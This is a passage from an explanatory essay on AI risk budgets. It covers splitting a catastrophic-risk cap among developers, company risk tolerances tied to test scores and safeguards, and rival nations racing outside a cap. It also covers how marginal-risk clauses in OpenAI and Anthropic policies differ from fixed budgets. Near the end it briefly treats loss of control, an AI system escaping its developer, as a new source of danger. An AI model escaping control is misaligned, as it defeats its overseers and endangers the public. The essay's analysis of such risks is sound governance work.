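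Shares could instead follow existing computing power. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* gives the example of a company that runs 20% of AI computing power and receives 20% of the risk budget. This is grandfathering, which tends to favour those already established. The paper also suggests giving larger risk budgets to early-stage projects than to organisations with advanced safety teams, just as poor countries might be given more room to emit. That seems backwards, because it would allow more risk to developers who are less able to control it.

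The AI Futures Project's example gives every leading company the same limit, whatever its size. This is simple, but a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. A government would need ownership rules to prevent this, and would have to shrink every company's share whenever a new one qualified.

A single developer can also use a risk budget internally. Campos and colleagues propose that a company set a risk tolerance, a stated level of risk that it commits not to exceed, and divide it among the abilities it wants its models to have. A company that wants to sell programming tools might allocate most of its tolerance to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and leave little for biological risks.

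The company would then turn each part into a test score and a required safeguard. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, needs a specified level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company can't provide that protection, it has to stop development until it can. Engineers can then work with scores and safeguards they can check, but someone still has to estimate how the two together affect the risk.

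Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the aviation authority does for aircraft. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly stated its tolerance. A tolerance of 1% a year is a ceiling rather than a budget, because it renews every year. If five developers each used it in full for ten years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 40%, assuming the risks were independent. A developer that divides its own allowance sensibly may still not know how much risk the others are taking.

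### Rivals outside the cap

The calculation behind the 1% cap allocates the entire cumulative hazard of 0.511 to three American companies, which leaves nothing for developers in China or elsewhere. If foreign developers added an independent 20% risk to the American companies' 40%, the total risk would be 52%.

The AI Futures Project would let the United States tighten its limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. Under a carbon budget, by contrast, when one country emits more than its share, the others have to emit less to keep the world within the total.

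Relaxing the limit can still be rational. Suppose American companies would run a 50% risk by going fast enough to stay ahead, while a careless rival that overtook them would run a 75% risk. Going faster would then be safer. But the rival's government may reason the same way about American companies, and both would then relax their limits. As in the dispute over Mars, a limit that rises whenever a competitor takes more risk can't guarantee that total risk stays within a fixed budget.

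The group argues that an American cap would still help. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and would be longer if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead may give China a more capable model to steal. Slowing down while improving security could lengthen the lead. And China may follow voluntarily, since it has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

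The United States alone, though, could gain only about a year. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, which would also give governments time to develop better ways of estimating risk. In the meantime, companies could agree on a limit among themselves, but the group considers this very fragile because a single company could restart the race by breaking the agreement.

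### Judging a company by what it adds

Some AI companies' safety policies account for rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since rewritten, had a similar clause. It said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already created a serious danger, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to that danger would be small.

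Marginal risk clauses compare the world in which a company releases a model with the world in which it doesn't, given what everyone else is already doing. A risk budget compares everyone's combined risk with a fixed total.

The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose five companies each offer a model that would help an attacker build a biological weapon. The attacker needs only one of them, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 10%. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero. Yet most of the danger might disappear if all five withdrew their models.

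Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the existing hazard by no more than 10%. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after 24 releases that each add the full 10%, the hazard is almost ten times its starting level, even though every company followed the rule. If companies keep releasing models under such a rule, the total hazard could eventually exceed any fixed limit.

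The argument for the clauses is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, withholding a similar one hurts its developer a lot and protects almost nobody. A cautious company that gives up its place among the leaders also loses customers, researchers and influence over regulation, perhaps to a less careful competitor. Some models may lower total risk, for example by helping defenders find security flaws before attackers do. A budget that counted only the harm from such a model could block a release that would make the world safer.

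The companies also attached conditions. OpenAI's framework requires it to confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce any adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. These conditions make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

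The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A system that escapes from one company is a new source of danger even if a rival's system might escape too. If a rival poses a 20% risk and a second company adds an independent 5% risk, the total rises to 24%. The second company still adds four percentage points, compared with five if the rival posed no risk.

Marginal risk is a reasonable guide for a company, which controls only its own decisions, but a poor one for a government, which can require all five companies in the example to add safeguards at once. Courts have heard the same argument in climate cases. When Switzerland suggested that one country could do little about global warming, the European Court of Human Rights replied that each country is responsible for its own share.
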